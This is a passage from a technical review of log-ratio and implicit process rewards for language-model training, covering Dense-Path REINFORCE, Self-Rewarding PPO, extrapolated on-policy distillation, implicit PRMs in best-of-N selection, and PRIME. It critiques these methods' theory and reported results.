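Li, Vu and colleagues repeated the training with reference checkpoints from different points of the SFT run. For all four models, the win rate peaked with a checkpoint near the halfway point and fell with earlier or later ones. They explain that an early reference is too weak, which makes the rewards inflated and noisy, while a late one is so close to the SFT model that little signal remains.

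The size of the rewards can't be the whole explanation. The optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying every reward by a constant would change little. What the fine-tuned model learned after the reference checkpoint probably matters more. With an early reference, the ratio includes everything that fine-tuning taught, such as answering as an assistant instead of continuing the prompt. A model after SFT already does this, and more of it may not help. An early reference should also strengthen the pull towards long answers. With a very late reference, the ratio reflects only the last adjustments, many of which are due to chance in the last few batches.

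The choice of the halfway point is therefore empirical, based on one dataset and one length of training. It does not follow from the theory, and a different point might work better for demonstrations of mathematical proofs.

### What the theory supports

The equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning gives $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ as a reward, up to potential-based shaping. Subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ isn't potential-based shaping, because the subtracted terms don't cancel when summed over a response. By the same argument, $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a shaped version of a reward the half-trained model learned. Dense-Path REINFORCE therefore trains on the difference between two rewards, and the best policy for that difference may not be the best for either reward.

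The equivalence does support the reward without a reference, but that reward made all four models worse on Arena-Hard. Better optimisation wouldn't have made this reward useful because, as with the endogenous reward, the best policy under a matching entropy bonus is the model itself, which would score 50%. Without a bonus, the best policy is to always give the single most likely response.

The two formal results also need incompatible assumptions (see the section on inverse reinforcement learning). Theorem 2 concerns the reward that best separates the expert's text from the policy's, but Proposition 1 has no penalty, and without one no single reward is best. If the policy differs from the expert, some reward favours the expert's text, and doubling that reward doubles the gap. If the two match, all rewards are equally good. In IQ-Learn, Garg and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the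 rewards, requiring them to be smooth, or adding a squared penalty. Only the squared penalty is strongly convex.

Li, Vu and colleagues offer one more guarantee, for the case where the log-ratio $\hat r$ is only an approximation of the true reward $r$. If training raises the expected total of $\hat r$ by $m$, the true total rises by at least

$$m-2H\max_{s,a}|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)|,$$

where $H$ is the maximum length. The inequality is correct, but at $H=1024$ it multiplies the worst error on any token by 2,048. An error of 0.01 already subtracts about 20 from the guaranteed gain. The bound would be useful only if the log-ratio were almost exactly right everywhere.

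### Token rewards and end-of-response rewards

Li, Vu and colleagues attribute the advantage of token rewards over a single payment at the end to better credit assignment. Without discounting, however, the two have the same expected gradient. If the reward comes at the end, every token gets the full sum of the log-ratios as its weight. With token rewards, token $t$ gets only the part of the sum from $t$ onwards. The expected gradients differ by

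$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{k<t}\hat r_k\Big)\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=0.$$

The inner sum contains only rewards of earlier tokens, which are already fixed when the policy chooses $a_t$, so it acts as a baseline and does not change the expected gradient.

Any real advantage of token rewards must therefore come from lower variance or from the implementation. If the rewards of $T$ tokens were independent and each had variance $v$, a single reward at the end, equal to their sum, would give every weight a variance of $Tv$. With token rewards, the variance at token $t$ is $(T-t+1)v$, about half as much on average. The lower variance could matter here because the method uses one response per prompt and so can't compare several answers to the same question. The training code also uses clipping and other stabilising methods, which can affect the two sets of weights differently.

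The measured gaps fit this explanation. For LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, token rewards did better than the end-of-response reward by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points across the three judged tests. For Mistral the gap was 11 to 14 points, because training on the end-of-response reward left that model slightly worse than SFT. Both runs had the same expected gradient at the start, so a gap this large suggests the end-of-response run was unstable.

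Giving the whole reward at the end of a response is an extreme case of potential-based shaping, so by the same argument, a successful run in this experiment shows only that the total rewards for whole responses were useful, not that the log-ratio gave each token the right reward.

A discount breaks the equality because it gives later rewards less weight. Li, Vu and colleagues tried discounts from 0.93 to 1 and got the best win rates at 1 for all four models. With a discount of 0.95, the reward of the trained model's answers also fell more steeply as the answers went on.

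### Extrapolating beyond the demonstrations

A KL penalty shows what this reward asks for. Let the penalty have weight $\lambda$ and pull the policy towards the SFT model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}).$$

Combining the two terms gives

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)^{1/\lambda}}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

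Up to a constant, this is $-\lambda$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the normalised numerator. It is largest when that divergence is zero, so the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

The policy continues in the direction fine-tuning moved the model. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 under the reference and 0.6 and 0.4 under the SFT model. At $\lambda=1$, the unnormalised values are $0.6\times2=1.2$ and $0.4\times0.571=0.229$, so the best policy gives the responses probabilities 0.84 and 0.16. At $\lambda=0.5$, it gives the first response probability 0.95.

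Whether this is an improvement depends on why the probabilities moved. If the demonstrators would choose the first response 90% of the time and SFT stopped too soon, extrapolation brings the model closer to them. If they choose it 60% of the time because both responses are equally good, SFT had already matched them exactly, and extrapolation turns the difference between the checkpoints into a preference the demonstrators don't have. Extrapolation can also make the model more accurate than the demonstrators. If only the first response is correct, the new policy is right 84% of the time and the demonstrators 60%. But if the first response contains a mistake the demonstrators often make, the new policy makes it more often than they do.

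The best policy depends on the anchor, the model that the penalty pulls towards. If the anchor is the reference, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\lambda}$. At $\lambda=1$ this is the SFT model, so training would change nothing. Li, Vu and colleagues don't name their anchor. Their algorithm lists a KL weight among its inputs, but the printed loss has no KL term, and the appendix sets the weight to 0.00001.

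At that weight the choice hardly matters. A divergence of 100, which would be a drastic change, lowers the reward by only 0.001. The formula's exponent becomes 100,000, so a fully trained policy would put almost all its probability on the response with the highest ratio, even if both models gave that response a very low probability. In practice other things must have kept the policy near its starting point: a low learning rate, clipped updates, and the fact that training can directly raise the probability of only the responses the policy generates.

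### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, train on the same kind of ratio but set it up differently. Their reference is the pretrained model before any SFT, so the ratio covers all of the fine-tuning. They give the sum of the log-ratios as a reward at the end of the response and set the KL weight to 0.2 or 0.5. If the KL penalty pulls towards the SFT model, as is usual, the exponents in the formula are 5 and 2. They optimise with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update and trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward.

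They took the demonstrations from TULU-v2-mix, which has 326,000 instruction examples, and the prompts for reinforcement learning from another dataset. In some runs they also fine-tuned on 9,000 GPT-4 answers to prompts from that second dataset. Their tests include GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, so they provide some evidence about reasoning, unlike the Dense-Path experiments.

| Correct answers on GSM8K (%) | Pretrained | After SFT | After PPO |
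|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TULU only | 37.3 | 46.5 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B, TULU and GPT-4 answers | 37.3 | 35.2 | 41.4 |
| Mistral-7B, the same and 40,000 more from TULU | 37.3 | 27.5 | 30.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, TULU and GPT-4 answers | 50.1 | 47.3 | 53.2 |

PPO raised the score in every row, but the first gain is within the noise for a test of about 1,300 problems. In the other three rows, SFT had left the model worse at mathematics than before any fine-tuning, and PPO recovered part or all of the loss. The best Mistral score in the table still comes from the run without the GPT-4 answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that writing its own responses protects the model from overfitting to the demonstrations. The test counts only exact matches, so the model may instead have become better at giving answers in the expected form. The scores don't distinguish these explanations or show whether the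 reasoning steps improved.

Answer length affected the conversation results. After SFT on TULU and the GPT-4 answers, PPO raised LLaMA's plain win rate on AlpacaEval from 14.3% to 23.5%, but its length-controlled rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%. Mistral's plain rate rose from 16.2% to 21.2%, while its length-controlled rate fell from 22.6% to 21.7%. Longer answers seem to account for the whole gain in these two runs. With SFT on TULU alone, Mistral's length-controlled rate rose from 9.0% to 12.5%, but its plain rate rose more, from 4.6% to 13.2%. Longer answers could also have raised Dense-Path REINFORCE's plain win rates.

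Zhang and colleagues also tried using the log-ratio as a reward at each token, and found the opposite of what Li, Vu and colleagues found. The answers kept getting longer and their quality fell. Almost every token had a reward of zero or more, as one would expect when the reference is far from the SFT model. Giving the whole reward at the end of the answer stopped the growth, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the removal of the incentive to keep writing.

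That explanation can't be complete, because a response's token rewards add up to the single reward given at the end under the other scheme, so a long response scores equally well under both. The schemes differ in how the reward reaches each token. Their version of PPO multiplies a reward by 0.95 for every token between it and the choice it is supposed to influence, and relies on the critic for the rest. A reward 100 tokens later arrives directly with a weight of 0.6%, while a token's own reward arrives in full. Token rewards therefore encourage length immediately, whereas the effect of a reward at the end depends on what the critic has learned.

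Li, Vu and colleagues used no critic and a reference model closer to the fine-tuned one, which may be why they did not report the same problem. The two papers reach different conclusions about which scheme works better, but the difference is about optimisation, and neither result is evidence about whether the log-ratio identifies good tokens.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes the responses and the teacher scores them. The weight on each token is

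$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi$ is the student at that moment. This resembles the Dense-Path reward, except that the denominator moves with training. Once the student matches the teacher, every weight is zero and learning stops. A fixed reference would keep rewarding the same tokens after the student had reached the teacher.

On the student's own text, the average weight at each position is the negative of a KL divergence, so it is never positive. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that when most weights are negative, training works mainly by lowering the probabilities of sampled tokens by different amounts.

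Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, connect the two kinds of training. Adding and subtracting the log-probability under any reference turns distillation into reinforcement learning, with the teacher's log-ratio as the reward and a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the reference. They then multiply the reward by a scale $w$ and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[w\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

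The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,w}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-w}$. At $w=1$ the reference drops out and the student matches the teacher. Below 1 the student is between the reference and the teacher, and above 1 it goes past the teacher. If the teacher is the SFT model, this is the earlier extrapolation formula with $w=1+1/\lambda$. Dense-Path REINFORCE with a KL penalty towards the SFT model is therefore extrapolated distillation in which the student starts from the teacher.

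In practice the two methods weight tokens differently. Distillation usually sets the discount to zero, so a token's weight depends only on its own log-ratio. The equal-gradient argument then no longer applies, and it matters which token gets the reward. Ignoring later log-ratios does little harm if the ratio measures progress, as it does when the teacher is the student conditioned on success, because each ratio already reflects what can follow. But if the ratio reflects the teacher's typical wording, training makes the student copy that wording token by token.

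Yang and colleagues tested extrapolation on competition mathematics and programming. They trained the teachers from Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on checked answers, then distilled each teacher back into the original model, which was also the reference.

| Average accuracy (%) | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Distilled student, $w=1$ | 46.5 | 60.8 |
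| Distilled student, $w=1.25$ | 48.0 | 62.1 |

After another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the mathematics teacher reached only 46.9%, still below the extrapolated student. Yang and colleagues chose 1.25 after trying several values on these same tests, so the result may be overstated. They then used 1.25 in other experiments. With a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher, extrapolation raised the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3% in mathematics and a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 23.1% to 25.4%.

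These are better tests of reasoning than those in the Dense-Path paper, but they test a different source of reward. The 4-billion-parameter teachers had learned from correct answers and from passed unit tests, so moving from the reference towards the teacher partly meant moving towards correct answers. A ratio from demonstrations has no such check on correctness, so the results support extrapolation as a procedure more than demonstrations as a source of reward.

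Extrapolation also amplified changes other than accuracy. The teachers wrote longer solutions than the original model, and the students with $w$ above 1 wrote even longer ones. Yang and colleagues suspect a length bias in the reward. But with a discount of zero, a token gets no credit for the rewards of later tokens, so accumulated reward can't be the cause. More likely, extrapolation amplified the teachers' shift towards longer solutions along with their other changes from the original model.

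At $w=1.5$, training sometimes became unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to tokens with very large log-ratios that reflect bias rather than quality. *REOPD* (2026) points out that the method applies the same multiplier to every token, and proposes varying the extrapolation with the signal's reliability.

The choice of reference model mattered here too. When teacher and student differ in size, the student's starting model is the convenient reference, but the ratio then reflects both what the teacher learned in training and the differences between a large and a small model. Yang and colleagues used the teacher's own starting model instead, and accuracy improved further in both mathematics and programming. This fits the split into authorship and progress, since a reference with the same origin as the tuned model removes many differences unrelated to the training.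 Using this reference requires access to the teacher's earlier version and more computation.

*RISE* (2026) applies the same idea to a single model. It compares the model before and after a round of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, extends the change in log-probabilities or weights by a chosen factor, and distils the result back into the model. Like Dense-Path REINFORCE, it takes the direction of the change from two checkpoints of one model, but the training between them used final answers instead of demonstrations.

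## Process rewards from models trained only on final answers

Demonstrations include no attempts marked as failures, so a model trained on them doesn't learn which solutions end in a wrong answer. Outcome labels provide this information, and a program can produce them wherever the correct answer is known. In December 2024, Yuan and colleagues used only outcome labels to train an implicit process reward model (PRM), which scores steps by log-ratios. Zheng and colleagues use "implicit PRM" more broadly, for any PRM trained without step labels.

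### Training on whole solutions

1. Take 33,000 mathematics problems with known answers and have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, write eight solutions to each.
2. Compare each final answer with the known one. The label $l$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.
3. Make two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One stays fixed as the reference, and training changes the other.
4. Train the second copy so that the scaled log-ratio of a whole solution, $r(y)$, is high for right solutions and low for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues chose the scale $\beta=0.05$ by experiment.
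5. To score a new solution, divide it into steps and add up the token rewards within each step.

The last step relies on the prefix identity, which makes the scores of partial solutions consistent with those of whole ones. For step 4, one option is the cross-entropy loss, which treats the sigmoid of the reward as the predicted probability that the solution is right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\,l\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big)-(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(y))\big).$$

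The DPO loss instead compares a right solution $y^+$ with a wrong solution $y^-$ to the same problem:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)\big).$$

Yuan and colleagues also tried two other losses from preference learning, NCA (noise contrastive alignment) and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation). In their setup, DPO and NCA need pairs of one right and one wrong solution, so they can't use a problem whose solutions are all right or all wrong. Cross-entropy and KTO take each solution separately. This matters when data are scarce, because even if the model solves a problem half the time, two solutions form a usable pair only half the time. With two solutions per problem, the DPO version had too little data to train well. The cross-entropy version improved all three models it was tested with, even when it had only one solution per problem.

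The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how a label for a whole solution can produce different scores for its steps. Every token in a solution gets the same weight in the update, $\beta(l-\sigma(r))$. At the start of training the two copies are identical, so $r$ is zero and the weight is +0.025 for a right solution and −0.025 for a wrong one. If eight solutions to a problem open with the same sentence and four of them are right, the updates to that sentence cancel. Suppose four of the solutions then take step A, and three of those are right. Step A gets three upward updates and one downward. If the other four take step B and only one is right, B gets one upward update and three downward. A therefore ends up with a positive log-ratio and B with a negative one.

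In practice, solutions to the same problem soon differ in wording, so few share an exact prefix. The model has to generalise from similar steps in other problems. This can teach it which methods tend to work, but the same updates also raise the score of any phrase or layout that is more common in correct solutions.

### Choosing the best of several solutions

Yuan and colleagues tested the scores with best-of-N selection, in which a generator model writes $N$ solutions to a problem and the scorer picks one. They measured how often the chosen solution had the right answer. Each solution's score was the lowest score among its steps. The problems came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the generators were Mistral-7B-Instruct and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 models.

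For comparison, they trained two other PRMs on the same problems and solutions. One used Math-Shepherd's method of sampling continuations from each step. The other used AutoPSV, which trains a model to predict the final outcome from each step, then uses its predictions to label the steps.

| Correct answers (%) | Mistral-7B, N = 64 | Llama-8B, N = 64 | Llama-70B, N = 64 | Average over N = 4, 16, 64 |
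|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Likelihood under the untrained Llama-8B | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |

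The KTO version ties with AutoPSV and scores below Math-Shepherd, although Yuan and colleagues write that all four versions outperform the baselines. The cross-entropy version leads Math-Shepherd by 0.6 points, or three problems in 500, and the table has no error bars. The DPO version has a larger advantage, which holds for all three generators.

More candidates didn't always help. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, the cross-entropy version's accuracy fell from 70.6% with 4 candidates to 67.2% with 64. A larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that the scorer overrates. Majority voting, which needs no scorer, did better than either the cross-entropy or the KTO version alone. Both versions beat it when their scores weighted the votes, and the cross-entropy version was then the best of the four.

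The clearest advantage of an implicit PRM is that it takes less computation. Math-Shepherd used about 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version for collecting data and training, because an implicit PRM needs no extra continuations. This ratio refers to computation, although the paper's abstract describes it as using less than 1/38 of the training data. Both methods started from the same solutions.

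Scoring with the likelihood ratio takes more compute than scoring with a single model, because it runs the reference model as well as the tuned one. When the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, scoring them added 22% to the compute used for generation, about twice as much as scoring with a single model. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, scoring took twice as much compute as generation.

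### Extra step labels

Yuan and colleagues then trained the DPO version further on Math-Shepherd's step labels, and its average fell from 50.4% to 50.1%. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because Math-Shepherd's labels are noisy and a different training method might have used them better.

There are further reasons for caution. Math-Shepherd's labels come from the same answer key as the outcome labels, so they provide no independent check on whether a step is valid. The loss may also have been unsuitable. As printed, it uses the absolute value of each step's reward, so a positive label would push a negative reward further below zero instead of raising it. Unless this is a misprint, the training worked against some of the labels. The test also counted only final answers, so it could have missed an improvement in the step scores.

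### Scoring without the reference

The reference model was unnecessary for best-of-N selection. When Yuan and colleagues scored solutions with the DPO-trained model's log-probabilities alone, accuracy at $N=64$ changed from 28.8% to 27.8%, from 57.0% to 57.6%, and from 72.2% to 73.2% for the three generators. Leaving the reference model out of training as well gave about the same average, 50.3%.

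They suggest that this works because the starting model had already been through preference training and could recognise good steps. The last row of the table supports this. Llama's own likelihood, without training on outcome labels, raised average accuracy from 39.1% to 45.8%, slightly above the KTO version. That gain is more than half of the best implicit PRM's. The outcome labels appear to have helped, but much of the improvement in this test didn't require them.

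Yuan and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for dropping the reference, which they treat as a uniform distribution. They argue that its log-probability is a constant that cancels when scores are compared. But the constant applies to each token, so it is twice as large for a 40-token step as for a 20-token step and does not cancel between them. Dropping the reference therefore penalises long steps in a way that a uniform reference would not.

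By contrast, subtracting the reference helped on RM-Bench, where the responses are made to differ in length and formatting. In best-of-N selection, one generator writes all the candidates, so the reference probably has less variation in style to correct.

### Good scorers that solve fewer problems

The tuned model is still a language model, so it can also write solutions. Yuan and colleagues compared this ability with its performance as a scorer.

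| Model | Problems solved on MATH-500 (%) | Average as a scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| After DPO | 25.8 | 50.4 |
| After NCA | 35.6 | 49.4 |
| After cross-entropy | 28.6 | 48.4 |
| After KTO | 46.6 | 45.7 |

The model that was best at scoring reasoning was the worst at solving problems. Only one model improved at solving, and it was the worst at scoring. In the ideal case, however, the tuned model is the reference model conditioned on success, so it would solve every problem that the reference model has any chance of solving.

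The DPO model falls short of this ideal, as the ceiling on the score of correct answers shows. The ceiling also holds across all the problems pooled together, so if the measured accuracies are close to the success rates under ordinary sampling, the DPO model's average log-ratio on the reference's correct solutions is at most $\ln(25.8/45.2)=-0.56$. Training therefore made correct solutions less likely on average. The model could still rank solutions well because wrong ones lost even more probability.

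Both losses allow this. DPO depends only on the gap between the right solution and the wrong one, so both can become less likely as long as the gap widens. Cross-entropy does favor making right solutions more likely, but only very weakly at $\beta=0.05$. For a problem that the reference solves 45% of the time, the average reward of new correct solutions can't exceed 0.04, which lowers their loss only from 0.69 to 0.67. Most of the improvement on new solutions must therefore come from making wrong ones less likely. Neither loss controls where that probability goes, so it can move to wrong solutions outside the training set.

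The progress terms of a correct solution can't add up to less than zero, so the negative average must come from the authorship terms. A negative score may therefore mean that a step advances the solution but the tuned model has become less likely to write it.

### Whole answers as evidence about steps

Best-of-N selection is weak evidence about single steps because it checks only the chosen final answer. A scorer could give zero to every step except the last, and give the last step a negative score if the final answer is wrong. It would choose a right answer whenever one was available, but it couldn't find the error in any solution.

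In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba, report that existing process reward models (PRMs) partly judge the final answer rather than the reasoning. A large share of the lowest step scores fell on the step that gives the final answer. When the lowest step score determines a solution's score, as in Yuan and colleagues' test, such a PRM scores the solution largely by its answer.

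Best-of-N selection can also favour a scorer that is worse at judging steps. Generators sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the test counts these solutions as correct. A scorer that overlooks the faulty reasoning therefore succeeds, while one that rejects the solution may select a wrong answer instead. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on human step labels and another on labels from sampled continuations. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM with human labels averaged 64.9%, the other PRM 65.9%, and majority voting 66.2%. On a benchmark for finding the first faulty step, the PRM with human labels scored 16 points higher than the other PRM.

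Gao and colleagues found a similar conflict when they varied the weight of early and late prefixes in their method, which uses the final outcome as the training target for every prefix. With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, emphasising late prefixes gave 46.5% in best-of-N selection on MATH-500, against 43.1% when emphasising early ones. Emphasising early prefixes was better for finding faulty steps. Late prefixes contain most of the solution and often the answer itself, so learning from them is more useful for choosing a finished solution than for finding where it went wrong.

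### Comparisons with explicit reward models

An explicit reward model has a separate output for the score, usually a linear function of the network's internal representation of the text. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit and implicit reward models on agent tasks, in which a language model acts in an environment over many steps. The nine tasks included online shopping, household chores in a text simulation, and text games. Both reward models were based on Llama-3-8B and were trained on three of the tasks.

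The explicit model learned step values from a tree search that tried many continuations. The implicit model learned from 16 complete attempts at each training task. The third method used a language model as a judge, without further training. Each method chose the best of five attempts by an agent not trained on these tasks.

| Method | Average score over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| No selection, most likely action at each point | 52.7 |
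| Explicit reward model | 61.5 |
| Implicit reward model | 54.7 |
| Language model as judge | 52.1 |

The implicit model did better with an agent fine-tuned on the three training tasks. It raised the household score from 71.6 to 94.8, as much as the explicit model did. It improved the other two tasks by 4 to 5 points, while the explicit model improved them by about 9.5. Much of its weakness therefore appeared on new tasks or with a different agent. On a planning game outside the training tasks, its choices also got worse once there were many candidates.

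The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the log-ratio, because the explicit model also had the step values from the search. The implicit model may also have had targets that no model could match. Xia and colleagues used squared error to fit its reward to a progress score between 0 and 1, which averaged above zero. If the reference was the agent that wrote the attempts, the average reward over those attempts can't be above zero. This may not explain the whole gap, because an equal shift in reward for every attempt at a task would leave their order unchanged.

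*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a better controlled comparison of log-ratio and explicit rewards, using the same data, loss and starting model for both and changing only how the reward is computed. According to Gao and colleagues, this and related work found that log-ratio rewards can generalise worse than explicit ones when the test text differs from the training text.

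In Gao and colleagues' own best-of-N tests, where the candidates came from the same model as the training solutions, the difference between the implicit PRM and the explicit Q-RM, which learns token scores from pairs of responses, almost disappeared. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the implicit PRM averaged 46.7% on two sets of mathematics problems and Q-RM averaged 47.3%. The endogenous reward, which uses no outcome labels, averaged 40.5%. It also scored lowest with the three other models they tested, 2.4 to 4.4 points behind the implicit PRM. Outcome labels therefore added information that likelihood alone lacked.

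Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, directly tested models on partial responses. The models were trained on about 72,000 pairs of responses, mostly to general requests, with the preferred response in each pair labeled. The test measured how often each model identified the preferred response in new pairs, first from the whole responses and then from only the first half of each. The third model in the table is an explicit model trained with extra penalties that tie its score at every token to its final score.

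| Correct choices (%) | Whole, 0.6B | First half, 0.6B | Whole, 32B | First half, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explicit model | 83.9 | 48.0 | 93.5 | 60.1 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 78.2 | 73.6 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Explicit model with added penalties | 84.2 | 63.5 | 93.6 | 88.9 |

At the smaller size, the ordinary model did no better than chance on half responses, because its training used only the score at the last token. The implicit PRM did much better on them without any labels for partial responses, which supports the central idea of Yuan and colleagues. Some of this accuracy could come from length, since a prefix score is a sum over tokens and longer responses have longer halves.

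The implicit PRM was less accurate on whole responses at every size, and it gained less from a larger model. At 32 billion parameters, the explicit model trained on partial responses beat it on both tests. Nikulkov trained the implicit PRM with different software and a much lower learning rate, so these differences may account for part of the gap.

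## Reinforcement learning with an implicit process reward updated during training

An implicit PRM learns from solutions a model has already written. During reinforcement learning the policy changes, so its solutions soon differ from the ones the PRM learned from. The policy may also learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the PRM alongside the policy. Its method, PRIME, needs no labels beyond the final-answer checks already used to train the policy.

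### The training loop

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 responses by Llama-3.1-70B to questions in mathematics, programming and biomedicine. Three copies of the resulting SFT model serve as the policy, the scorer (the tuned model in the ratio) and the reference.

1. Sample 256 prompts and have the policy write four responses to each.
2. Score each outcome. A mathematics response gets 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise, and a program gets the fraction of test cases it passes.
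3. Drop prompts that are too easy or too hard. The code's documentation, *PRIME* (2025), sets the accepted range at 20% to 80%. With four responses, this removes the mathematics problems whose responses are all right or all wrong.
4. Compute the token rewards from the scorer and the reference, with $\beta=0.05$.
5. Update the scorer on the same responses and outcomes, using the cross-entropy loss.
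6. Combine the token rewards and the outcomes into an advantage, which is the weight each token gets in the policy update.
7. Update the policy with PPO's clipped loss.

By default, step 4 computes the rewards with the scorer from before the update in step 5. Recomputing them after the update made the scorer more accurate but left the policy's training rewards about the same.

The scorer and the reference start out identical, so every token reward in the first round is zero. Later differences between them come from outcome labels on the policy's own responses, not from the demonstrations. For example, the model learned from the demonstrations to label its steps with actions such as "ASSESS" and "VERIFY", but both models start with this habit, so it cancels in the ratio. In Dense-Path REINFORCE, by contrast, the ratio measures what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning on demonstrations.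 PRIME's scorer can still come to reward a stylistic habit if it is more common in correct responses.

The method also works without demonstrations. When Cui and colleagues skipped the SFT stage, the 7-billion-parameter model learned faster and overtook Qwen's own instruction-tuned version in mathematics within 32 steps. Progress stalled after about 50 steps. They think this may be because its responses became less varied.

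If the responses are sampled from the reference model and the scorer can represent any distribution, minimizing the scorer's loss turns the scorer into the reference model conditioned on success. Let $u$ be the scorer's probability for a whole response divided by the reference's. The loss is $\log(1+u^{\beta})$ for a wrong response and $\log(1+u^{-\beta})$ for a right one. The loss for a wrong response approaches zero as $u$ does, so the scorer should give wrong responses no probability. The loss for a right response is convex in $u$, so its average is lowest when every right response has the same ratio, $1/p$, where $p$ is the reference's success rate. These are the ratios of the conditioned model, whose token rewards measure progress. Cui and colleagues instead describe the optimum as the outcome reward plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The reward for a right response would then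 be exactly 1 higher than for a wrong one, but the loss keeps falling as the gap widens beyond 1.

Real training departs from this ideal because the scorer learns from only a few responses to each problem, sampled from a policy that moves away from the reference. The prefix identity implies that a prefix score still averages over the SFT model's completions, even after the policy has become better at finishing a solution. Cui and colleagues therefore also tried using the latest version of the policy as the reference, and the training rewards were similar.

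### Results against outcome rewards alone

The main comparison is with RLOO, which is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, trained on the outcome rewards alone.

| Correct (%) | SFT model | Outcome only, 240 steps | PRIME, 240 steps | PRIME, 592 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| Minerva | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
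| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 | 42.1 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Average, as printed | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 43.9 |

Two of the printed averages don't match the scores in their columns. PRIME's seven scores at 592 steps average 43.8, and the table prints 43.9, a negligible difference. The seven outcome-only scores average 38.1, but the table prints 36.9. Unless one of those scores is a misprint, PRIME's lead at 240 steps is 2.9 points instead of 4.1. With either average, outcome rewards alone account for most of the improvement over the SFT model.

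PRIME was level or ahead on every test, but the table compares single training runs. AIME has only 30 problems, and PRIME's score on it went from 20.0 to 13.3 and back to 20.0 between steps 80 and 240. Averages over 16 attempts per problem are steadier, and on these PRIME led by 17.3% to 15.4% on AIME and by 49.2% to 43.8% on AMC. The table has no outcome-only run of 592 steps to compare with PRIME's score of 43.9. In a separate comparison over 800 steps, Cui and colleagues report a 3.7% advantage for PRIME. With 16 responses per prompt instead of four, they report about 4.4%.

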